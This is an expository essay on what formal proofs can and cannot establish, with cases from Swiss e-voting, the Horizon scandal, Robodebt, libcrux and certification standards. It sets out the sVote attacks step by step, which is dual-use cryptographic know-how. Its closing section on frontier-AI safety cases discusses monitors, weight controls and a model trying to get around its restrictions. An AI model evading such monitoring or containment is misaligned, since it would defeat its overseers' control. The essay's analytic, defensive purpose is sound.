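Amazon's proofs mostly serve Amazon and its customers, who all want the software to work. Election offices and courts have to convince people who have reason to doubt the result, such as a losing candidate or a defendant incriminated by a computer record. These people rarely get to examine the program, and they may not know whether the program that experts examined is the one that ran.

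### Evidence about a program and evidence about a result

A proof about a program covers every run. To use it as evidence about an election, officials also have to show that the counting computer ran the verified program unaltered and behaved as the proof's machine model predicts.

A proof about a result covers a single run. For an input *x*, the computer delivers its output *y* together with some evidence *e*, and a separate checker *V* examines all three. If the checker is sound and *S* is the specification, then:

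> If *V*(*x*, *y*, *e*) accepts, then *S*(*x*, *y*) holds.

This doesn't depend on the program that produced *y*. Paper ballots serve the same purpose without mathematics, because officials can count them by hand regardless of what the counting machine did.

Rivest and Wack (2006), of MIT and the US standards agency NIST, proposed a requirement for voting systems that they called software independence. A system is software-independent if an undetected error or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. They recommended that election offices prefer such systems and avoid all others. Machines that print a paper record for the voter to check can qualify, as can some cryptographic systems.

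A formally verified voting machine that keeps no paper record is not software-independent. The proof makes an error less likely, but if one of its premises is false, the machine can still report the wrong winner without leaving a trace. A paper record exposes an error only if voters read it and officials compare it with the count. Detecting an error doesn't correct it, so a stronger version of software independence requires that officials can correct the outcome without rerunning the election.

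### The Swiss shuffle proof

Switzerland tried to use cryptography to provide evidence about election results. Its postal service, Swiss Post, offered an internet voting system called sVote, developed by the Spanish company Scytl. Voters could check part of the process themselves. Each received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After they voted, the system sent back the codes for the answers it had received. If malicious software on a voter's computer had changed the vote, these codes should not have matched the ones on the sheet for the voter's chosen answers.

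The second check concerned the count. The system had to remove the link between voters and votes before it decrypted them. Several servers therefore took turns to reorder the encrypted votes and encrypt them again, so that nobody could match the new list to the old one. A dishonest server could have used this step to replace votes. Each server therefore had to give the auditors a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

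> For some reordering π, and for every position *i*: output vote *i* has the same content as input vote π(*i*).

The proof was meant to convince the auditors that such a reordering existed without revealing it. A server that had replaced a vote should have been unable to produce such a proof.

### How a false proof could pass

In March 2019 Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that a server could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed. The fault was in the commitments. A server commits to a number *a* by choosing a random number *r* and handing over

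> *C* = *H*ʳ × *G*ᵃ

where *H* and *G* are fixed parameters. The random *r* hides *a*. The server can later open the commitment by revealing both numbers. The shuffle proof works only if the server can't open the same commitment in two ways.

With small numbers, it can. Suppose that *H* is 2 and *G* is 8, and the server commits to *a* = 2 with *r* = 4. Then *C* = 2⁴ × 8² = 1,024. But 2¹ × 8³ is also 1,024, so the server can claim that it committed to 3. This works because 8 = 2³. In general, if the server knows a number *e* for which *G* = *H*ᵉ, it can replace *a* with any *b* as long as it also replaces *r* with

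> *r* + *e*(*a* − *b*)

The number *e* is called a trapdoor. The real system used numbers about 2,048 bits long and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so nobody could practically calculate *e* from *G* and *H*. But whoever generated the parameters could know it. In sVote, each server generated its own parameters by raising a fixed number to secret random exponents, and the trapdoor can be calculated directly from those exponents. An honest server would have erased them, but the auditors had no way to check whether a server had done so.

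In files that accompany the report, Lewis, Pereira and Teague give an example with four votes. The input contains two votes for candidate 2 and one each for candidates 3 and 7. In the output, one of the votes for candidate 2 has become a vote for candidate 3, so candidate 3 wins instead of candidate 2. The verification software still accepts the proof.

To replace votes in this way, the first server needed the random numbers that voters' devices had used to encrypt those votes, which malware on the devices could have supplied. In a second attack, the last server could add votes for one candidate without any data from voters' devices, if the election numbered candidates in a particular way and let voters choose several. In other elections, it could still make selected votes invalid.

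The fix is to derive the parameters from a public calculation, so that nobody can know a trapdoor. Auditors then have to repeat that calculation as well as check the shuffle.

Scytl had a formal proof that its system was verifiable, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think that the proof contained a mistake. But the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound, based on an informal reading of the original cryptographic paper, and did not model how the servers generated the parameters. That paper had stated the condition that the code failed to guarantee. The theorem therefore applied to a system with properly generated parameters, not to sVote. The three researchers found no evidence that anyone had introduced the fault deliberately.

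### A second fault, in the voters' check

Haines, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Not To Prove Your Election Outcome*, showed that the codes on the voters' sheets could fail too. The voter's device had to prove that its encrypted vote matched the encrypted codes. One part of that proof concerned a claim of the form *F* = *E*ᵏ, where *E* came from the encrypted vote and *k* was a secret key. To prevent cheating, the device had to answer a challenge *c*, which it calculated by hashing the numbers in the proof. The developers left *E* out of the hash, so a malicious device could work backwards:

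1. It chooses *F* and a further number *B* without regard to the claim.
2. It hashes them, with the other required values, to get the challenge *c*.
3. It calculates its answer *z* from *c* and *k*.
4. It now chooses *E* so that *E*ᶻ = *B* × *F*ᶜ, which is the equation that the server checks.

The claim *F* = *E*ᵏ is then almost certainly false, but the check succeeds. If the hash had included *E*, any change to *E* would also have changed the challenge, and the device could not have chosen *E* last. A device could use this trick to submit a meaningless vote while the voter received the right codes. The vote would show up as invalid only after decryption.

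The cryptographic method was sound when someone other than the prover supplied the statement to be proved, but in sVote the device producing the proof also supplied the statement. As with the shuffle, the developers used a component outside the conditions under which others had proved it secure.

### What Swiss law required

According to Haines and colleagues, the researchers found these faults thanks to Swiss election law. An ordinance set different requirements depending on how much of the electorate could vote online:

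- For up to 50% of voters, a system had to let individuals check that it had received their vote correctly. Four cantons had used the first version of sVote on this basis since 2016.
- For up to 100%, auditors also had to be able to check the whole count. Both guarantees had to hold as long as at least one of the components on the server side was honest.

The second requirement is weaker than full software independence, because it permits an undetectable error if every server-side component is faulty. It also let the designers trust the office that printed the code sheets.

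The ordinance also required public review for systems used at a certain scale. The source code had to be free and easy to obtain, and anyone could examine it, run it and publish studies of it. But Swiss Post had attached conditions, including a 45-day wait before publication. Lewis and colleagues did not accept them and worked from a copy circulating online. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern also found the trapdoor independently. Three separate discoveries suggest that the fault was not hard for a specialist to see once the code was available, even though Scytl's own proof had not exposed it.

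The old version, which cantons had used in binding votes, had one of the same weaknesses, and a system in the Australian state of New South Wales had another. No canton used sVote in the referendum of May 2019 or the federal elections that October.

### Votes that nobody could open

Swiss Post then offered a new system, and researchers kept finding problems in it before cantons used it. *A privacy attack on the Swiss Post e-voting system* (Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, 2022) describes how dishonest authorities could learn the votes of chosen people without detection, even if the required number of authorities were honest. Basel-Stadt resumed its trials in June 2023. The canton's government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt, lists the safeguards for such systems, including published source code, separate computers that are partly offline, and a rule that no single person may have access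 to votes. In August 2026 Swiss Post reported that participants in its latest public test had found no critical flaw and one high-risk issue, which concerned the system's availability (Swissinfo, *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities*, 2026).

A loss of availability had already caused the most serious failure of the new trials. On March 8, 2026, officials in Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes, almost all of them from Swiss citizens abroad. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* quotes a government spokesman as saying that staff tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked. The canton announced the problem too late for voters to use another method.

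The missing votes did not change any result. The margins were clear enough, according to Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026). A side that leads by more than the number of missing votes would still win if all of those votes went to the other side. If a result had been closer, the canton might have had to repeat the vote, because officials could detect the error but not correct it.

A shuffle proof can't prevent this kind of failure because it establishes only that any count the system produces is correct, not that the system will produce one. The canton blamed the failure on its own access to the ballot box, not on Swiss Post's system. The political scientist Michael Hermann replied, in Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*, that the system includes the people who run it and should make such errors impossible. Hermann is right that voters need the whole procedure to work,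 but the repair depends on which part failed. A better cryptographic proof would not have opened the ballot box, but a rehearsal with the real sticks and a few test votes might have revealed the problem in time.

SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* mentions that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to cancel an internal election a few months earlier because of a lost key. Election officials can reduce this risk by dividing the key into *n* parts, any *k* of which are enough to decrypt the votes. With five parts and *k* = 3, they can lose two parts and still count the votes, but any three holders can secretly work together to decrypt individual votes. Lowering *k* lets officials lose more parts, but it also lets a smaller group break secrecy. Spare copies of the key don't help if they all have the same fault, as the three sticks in Basel may have had.

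Prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected electoral fraud, and Basel-Stadt suspended its e-voting trials until the end of 2026. Its government acknowledged that it had violated a voter's political rights. The voter also wanted the government to address the election office's duty of care, but the Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible because she had already won the finding she had asked for, as Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports.

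Five other cantons still offered electronic voting on November 29, 2026. Neuchâtel was among them for the first time since 2019, and 9,755 of the 19,115 people registered for electronic voting there used it. Graubünden plans to extend its trials from 28 to 48 of its 100 municipalities in February 2027. Geneva, which once had its own system, wants to resume electronic voting using Swiss Post's, according to Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026).

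### The Post Office's Horizon system

When the British Post Office accused subpostmasters, who ran its branches, of theft and false accounting, its evidence was often the output of Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. The Post Office had nothing comparable to a shuffle proof. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of these cases.

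In December 2019 Peter Fraser, a High Court judge, ruled on Horizon's reliability in a case brought by 555 claimants. He found that the original system, which branches used until about 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its successor was somewhat better but still had many faults, and only the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable. Bugs in the earlier versions had created false shortfalls in branch accounts, and Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

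One of the bugs came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. A subpostmaster moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch and confirmed its arrival. The screen did not respond properly, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. It showed that the branch had received £32,000 instead of £8,000, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

A formal specification could have excluded this with a short requirement:

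> For every transfer *t*: the accounts contain at most one receipt for *t*.

A program that accepts the second confirmation violates it, so a proof attempt would have failed. Other problems were further from anything a proof of the accounting code could cover:

| What went wrong | What a proof could have done |
|---|---|
| Horizon recorded one delivery of cash several times | Excluded the fault, if the specification limited each transfer to one receipt |
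| A discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts | Excluded the fault, if the specification required both records to agree |
| Computers within a branch failed to exchange updates correctly | Excluded the fault only if the proof also covered the messaging software from another supplier |
| Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely | Shown that the software enforced the permissions, but not that Fujitsu should have had them |
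| The Post Office withheld evidence of faults and continued to prosecute | Nothing |

Remote access mattered because the Post Office had argued that only subpostmasters and their staff could have caused the shortfalls. Fraser found that Fujitsu employees could add, change or delete transactions without a subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some of their entries could appear to come from the branch. The Post Office had denied this for years. Even a fully verified accounting program would have processed such an entry correctly and still produced the wrong balance.

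Evidence about individual results would have helped more. If each branch had kept its own signed record of transactions, which Fujitsu could not alter, a subpostmaster could have compared it with the central accounts. An unexplained difference would have suggested a software fault or remote changes. This approach applies software independence to bookkeeping and does not require proof that Horizon was free of bugs.

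### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. The Commission thought that certifying complicated systems had become impractical, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by incorrect input.

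In theory, prosecutors still had to prove guilt and a defendant had only to produce some evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for records of Horizon's errors before her trial in 2010. Fujitsu had documented the disappearing discrepancies a few weeks earlier, but the jury never heard about them and convicted her of stealing £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021.

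The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. The Post Office's side stressed that Horizon processed vast numbers of transactions and that only a tiny share went wrong. But a court needs to know how often a shortfall that somebody has already found comes from a bug. If bugs cause *b* shortfalls and dishonest staff cause *h*, and there are no other causes, the share due to bugs is:

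> *b* / (*b* + *h*)

A program's low overall failure rate is weak evidence against one accused person if theft is also rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that out of three million monthly branch accounts, bugs cause a serious shortfall in 300 and theft causes one in another 300. Horizon would be correct for 99.99% of the accounts, yet half of the people accused over a shortfall would be innocent. The same reasoning applies to a verified program.

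In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute, but it left the presumption in place. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible replacements. It suggested that a new rule could concentrate on evidence that software generates and leave out routine material such as text messages and photographs.

Lawyers and computer scientists including Paul Marshall had already proposed a two-stage procedure. A party that relies on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors, security audits and change records. If these raised serious doubts, the party would have to prove that the record was reliable. The procedure would avoid the main weakness of the old rule, which let a witness confirm in general terms that a system was working, and it wouldn't require an expert hearing for every till receipt.

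Formal verification could fit into the second stage. A company could disclose the theorem it proved, the assumptions behind the proof, and evidence that the verified version was running on the day in question. The defendant's expert could then look for faults in what the proof doesn't cover. But if a court accepted the claim "formally verified" without this material, defendants would face a stronger presumption than the one that failed the subpostmasters. They would have to find a false premise in a proof that few people can read, and their accuser would again hold the records that might expose it.

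### Robodebt and the unlawful rule

Horizon miscalculated, but in other failures the program and the official rules define the calculation differently. English breast-screening services failed to invite many women for a final examination, and officials estimated in 2018 that this might have shortened 135 to 270 lives. Bernardi and colleagues report that the official review traced the failure to the computer system defining age differently from the national specification. To verify such a system against the specification, engineers would have had to state precisely when a woman reaches the upper age limit, which might have exposed the mismatch.

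Australia's Robodebt scheme had a more basic defect, because the rule itself was unlawful. From 2015, the government used it to look for people who had received too much in welfare payments. The payments depended on a person's income in each two-week period. The tax office knew only the yearly total, so the scheme divided that total *Y* by 26:

> assumed income in each fortnight = *Y* / 26

If the average conflicted with what people had reported, they had to prove their real earnings, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Anyone who could not was likely to receive a bill.

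Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims A$600 a fortnight for the other half. In this simplified version, the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150. The student owes nothing, but the scheme averages the yearly income of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight. It therefore calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on welfare, and demands A$2,275.

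Engineers could have proved that the program calculated every average and bill as the scheme required. The student could also have repeated the calculation by hand and got the same figure, so evidence about the individual result would have been no better than the proof. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone. Another judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

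The engineers should have taken the specification from the statute. It would then have required each payment to depend on the income in that fortnight, and the student's case would have been a counterexample. This is a good reason to involve lawyers when engineers write specifications for public services. But a royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Officials went ahead anyway, so they had already been warned of the problem that a failed proof would have revealed.

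## Certification and the claim that software is verified

Courts, election offices and most customers can't read a proof, so they have to rely on someone else's statement that software is verified. That statement may come from a certifier who follows a published standard, or only from the developer. The difference matters for the fifth premise, that those who rely on a proof can tell what it proves.

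### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products, with seven levels of assurance. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which names the product's version and configuration, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. The certificate therefore doesn't cover threats that the vendor left out.

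The highest level, EAL7, requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of what the product does and a formal description of its overall design, with proofs that these agree. An informal argument is enough to connect the design to the source code, whereas the seL4 proofs extend to the machine code. But EAL7 also requires evidence that no proof about code supplies, so the laboratory repeats all of the vendor's tests, looks for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit, and checks how the vendor develops and delivers the product.

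Few products have reached EAL7, and they tend to be simple. One is the Fox DataDiode, which lets data into a protected network but not out. Its main guarantee comes from an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Vendors have little commercial reason to seek EAL7, since the countries that use Common Criteria generally have to accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2.

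### Aircraft software

The standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for airliner software whose failure could be catastrophic. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, lets developers meet some of them with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. In return, a developer has to:

- write the specification in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning
- justify that the method never reports a property as true when it is false
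- state and justify every assumption
- show that the compiler preserves the proved property, if the analysis covered only source code

Developers of aviation software who rely on tests must measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Those who replace tests with proofs must instead show that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. They still have to run some tests on the real flight computer, because analyzing the code can't establish that it works with the hardware. Aviation authorities approve software as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment, so the approval doesn't automatically carry over to other uses of the same program.

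### Paris Métro line 14

The European railway standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, "highly recommends" formal methods for software at its two highest safety levels. Developers may choose other techniques if they justify the choice. Either way, an independent assessor examines the software, the tests and the qualifications of the people involved.

The best-known railway example is line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since October 1998. Matra Transport wrote its safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers start from an abstract formal specification and refine it step by step into code, and a tool generates proof obligations for each step. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, reported that 115,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of Ada and produced 27,800 proof obligations. About 8% of these needed human help, which took some seven person-months.

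The developers dropped unit tests for this software but kept the later tests of the whole system. Patrick Behm and colleagues at Matra reported in 1999 that neither those tests nor the first months of service had revealed a bug in the proved code. In 2007 engineers at ClearSy, a company that sells tools for the B method, wrote that the software was still at version 1.0 with no known bug.

This is an excellent record, though the people who reported it had an interest in the method. The proof also covers only part of the system. The trains' computers attach a check code to each value and stop the train safely if the code no longer matches, which guards against hardware and compiler faults that the proof leaves out. Engineers also had to use conventional analysis to work out which software requirements would keep the trains from colliding. The certification evidence therefore included the proof,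 the protected hardware, the system tests and the safety analysis, so the record cannot be credited to the proof alone.

### The vulnerabilities in libcrux

Most claims that software is "formally verified" are made without certification. Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography, used the phrase for libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (February 2026) listed several faults in libcrux and in hpke-rs, Cryspen's library for encrypting messages to a public key. In the post, Symbolic Software accused the field of "verification theater", meaning formal methods that create an appearance of rigor without the substance. Symbolic Software sells security audits and Cryspen sells verified software, so neither is a neutral source, but readers can check many of their claims against public advisories.

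The first fault was already known because Filippo Valsorda had reported in November 2025 that the library produced different keys from the same input on different computers. On processors without a certain instruction, replacement code passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the results of SHA-3, a standard hash function. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) confirms that the error led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures.

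The most serious fault in hpke-rs was in the message counter, from which the library derives a nonce for each message. OSV's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) explains that the counter had 32 bits and silently returned to zero after 2³² operations. A program that sent 1,000 messages a second under one key would reach that point after about 50 days. The nonces would then repeat, which can expose messages, as in the attack on WPA2. A tool that checks for overflow would have flagged the addition if anyone had applied it to that code, so Symbolic's statement that formal verification is not designed to catch bugs like these is wrong in this case.

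A third fault shows that a program can fail even when the proof of one of its components is correct. Libcrux's verified decryption routine reports an error when a message is damaged. A library that adds quantum-resistant keys to a protocol called this routine and stopped the whole program on any error, so one malformed message could crash it. The developers had written the correct error handling but left it switched off.

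Three smaller findings concerned a missing check for an all-zero shared secret, a step in key generation that reduced the number of possible seeds from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, and a signature method that accepts two forms of each signature. PT Security's *PT-2026-21481* (2026), which reprints a Cryspen advisory, credits Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic with first reporting the seed problem.

More faults turned up in the software's implementation of ML-DSA, a signature method meant to resist quantum computers. GitLab's *Panic in Signature Hint Decoding During Verification* (2026) describes a missing check that the standard requires. In May, RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) disclosed that the software could accept an invalid signature made with a malicious key on some Intel-compatible processors.

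| Finding | Where it lay | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong SHA-3 results | Unverified replacement code | GitLab; fixed in version 0.0.4 |
| Repeated nonces | Unverified code in hpke-rs | OSV; rated 9.3 out of 10 |
| Crash on a malformed message | Unverified caller of verified code | Cryspen's advisory covers fixes to this library |
| Missing all-zero check | Unverified code in hpke-rs | Cryspen's advisory covers fixes to hpke-rs |
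| Fewer possible seeds | Unverified code around HACL* | PT Security; fixed, with severity rated zero |
| Two forms of each signature | Missing step in the ECDSA code | No known advisory |
| Missing check in ML-DSA | Unverified code, according to Kobeissi | GitLab; fix published |
| Invalid ML-DSA signature accepted | Code for AVX2 processors; unclear whether verified | RustSec; fixed in version 0.0.9 |

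The finding about two signature forms is the weakest. Bitcoin's rules forbid the second form, but the general ECDSA standard allows it, so accepting it is a vulnerability only in programs that assume each signature is unique.

### Cryspen's reply and the counterclaim

Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that its guarantees extend only to the verified modules. He admitted one bug in the replacement code and one in an unverified wrapper around HACL*, but wrote that nobody had found any in the verified code. He added that users also have to trust the Rust compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. The available evidence supports his general point for the faults in the first five rows of the table. However, Symbolic Software noted that he did not mention hpke-rs or its repeated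 nonces.

Symbolic then claimed to have found three errors inside the verified part, in the formal specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key. ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits and later expands them. To expand *y*, the official standard multiplies it by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number, which a program can calculate as

> (3,329 × *y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

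The formal specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. With *d* = 10 and *y* = 1, the exact value is about 3.25, which the standard rounds to 3, but the specification gives 4. Symbolic claimed that the formula is wrong for every input at all five settings of *d*, which slightly overstates the error, because when *d* is 11 it is wrong for 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

The second error was a missing conversion between two representations of the same data. The third was a lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit, apparently copied from a similar lemma and never corrected. No advisory or independent review appears to confirm the three findings, so apart from the arithmetic, the evidence for them is the passages Symbolic quotes from Cryspen's public code.

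If the quotations are accurate, the program was correct in all three cases and the errors were in the mathematical statements about it. Symbolic argued that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code was correct against a wrong definition. But the code used the correct rounding formula, so an attempt to prove this would have failed and exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic, the mistake was not exposed because Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept the relevant modules without checking them, while the project's documentation listed their correctness as verified.

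Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Both accounts can be true if the automatic run includes these modules but accepts their proofs without checking them. His statement about bugs would then be true in the narrow sense that the compiled code was correct. But a customer who read "yes" in the documentation would have believed that the proofs had been checked when they had not, and the fifth premise would be false.

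In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later counted thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. In one of those four, the ML-DSA proofs took as an axiom a wrong description of how certain processors multiply. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented the limits of verification and ran the proofs. Disclosure was a separate problem. According to Symbolic, an outsider filed the only advisory for the SHA-3 fault. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

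### OpenAI's Yang–Mills announcement

A machine-checked theorem can also be narrower than the announcement about it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, exists as rigorous mathematics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported for the reviewing committee that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that its theory was Yang–Mills theory. The proof then passed stronger tests that they devised. OpenAI had also announced a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Peter Woit, a critic at Columbia University, objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the proposed model has no Higgs field and so can't be such a completion. OpenAI did wait for the Lean formalization before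 announcing anything, according to the statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company left the release and the assignment of credit to outside experts and sought no academic credit for its models.

### How an assurance case uses a proof

An assurance case is meant to prevent this kind of overreach. Its author starts with the claim that matters to users, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For example, a hospital that encrypts patient records with a verified library might start with the claim that nobody without a key can read the records it sends.

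| Smaller claim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The encryption method is secure | Years of failed attempts to break it | A new attack |
| The formal specification matches the standard | Official test vectors and expert review | A wrong constant |
| The code meets the specification | Machine-checked proof | A module that the checker skipped |
| The hospital's software uses the library correctly | Tests, fuzzing and code review | An ignored error message |
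| The hospital runs the verified version | Build records and signed releases | A local change |
| The supplier repairs faults in time | Advisories and dates of past repairs | A fault that nobody disclosed |

The proof supports only the third claim, but supports it very strongly if someone has run the proof. The build records are process evidence about how people produced and installed the software. Incident data can show which claim failed. For example, the SHA-3 fault would not count against the third claim if the author had listed the replacement code as unverified. An empty incident record is weak evidence for a young library, because few people may have used or examined it.

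People can write an assurance case without looking hard for reasons to doubt it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe. A proof in an assurance case could make this problem worse if reviewers focused on the part that a computer had already checked.

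### Safety cases before frontier training

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before companies train frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Such a case would probably need several kinds of claim, and proofs could support only some of them.

| Claim | What a proof could show | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the training environment can't reach the internet | The isolation software and its settings permit no connection, if the machine model is right | Attacks by a red team and monitoring of network traffic |
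| Only authorized staff can copy the model's weights | The software enforces the permissions | Checks on staff and on physical access |
| Training stops when a monitor raises an alarm | The stop command always takes effect | Tests of whether the monitor notices dangerous behavior |
| The model will not acquire a dangerous ability | Nothing useful with current methods | Forecasts from smaller models and tests during training |
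| The model will not try to get around its restrictions | Nothing useful with current methods | Tests of its behavior and records of past incidents |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing, because this is a question of values | A decision by people with the authority to make it |

The provable claims are useful because they could help prevent failures like that of OpenAI's internet restriction the same month. But a company could prove the first three claims to the extent shown in the table and still know little about the model. There is no finished network to examine before training, and the trained network is far too large for existing verification tools.

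The evidence for the fourth and fifth claims must therefore come from forecasts and experiments, which can prove wrong once training is under way. A safety case that a regulator approves at the start would need stopping points where the developer compares the forecasts with new test results. It would also need outside reviewers, since a developer that has already paid for the computers has a strong reason to find its own argument convincing.

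### What a statement of verification should list

Developers can make the fifth premise easier to meet without waiting for a certifier. An honest statement that software is verified would list five things:

1. **The theorem**, both in the formal language and in a plain sentence. For ML-KEM that sentence might be: "For every input of the correct length, decryption returns the result that the standard prescribes." The statement should also name obvious properties that were not proved, such as resistance to timing attacks.
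2. **The assumptions**, including every axiom about the processor and the system libraries, with the evidence for each.
3. **The excluded code**, file by file, including wrappers, replacement code for particular processors, and the compiler if the proof doesn't cover it.
4. **The checker**, with its version, the command that runs the full proof, and a list of everything it accepted without checking.
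5. **The version** of the software, with the compiler settings and processors to which the result applies, and the date of the last complete run.

With such a list, a libcrux user could have seen that the SHA-3 replacement code had no proof, and could have tested it on the affected computers. The fourth item would have revealed any unchecked ML-KEM modules. A customer who can't read the theorem can still hire someone to run the command and compare the excluded files with the ones in the product. As with the Swiss rules for voting software, this works only if outsiders can get the source code and publish what they find.
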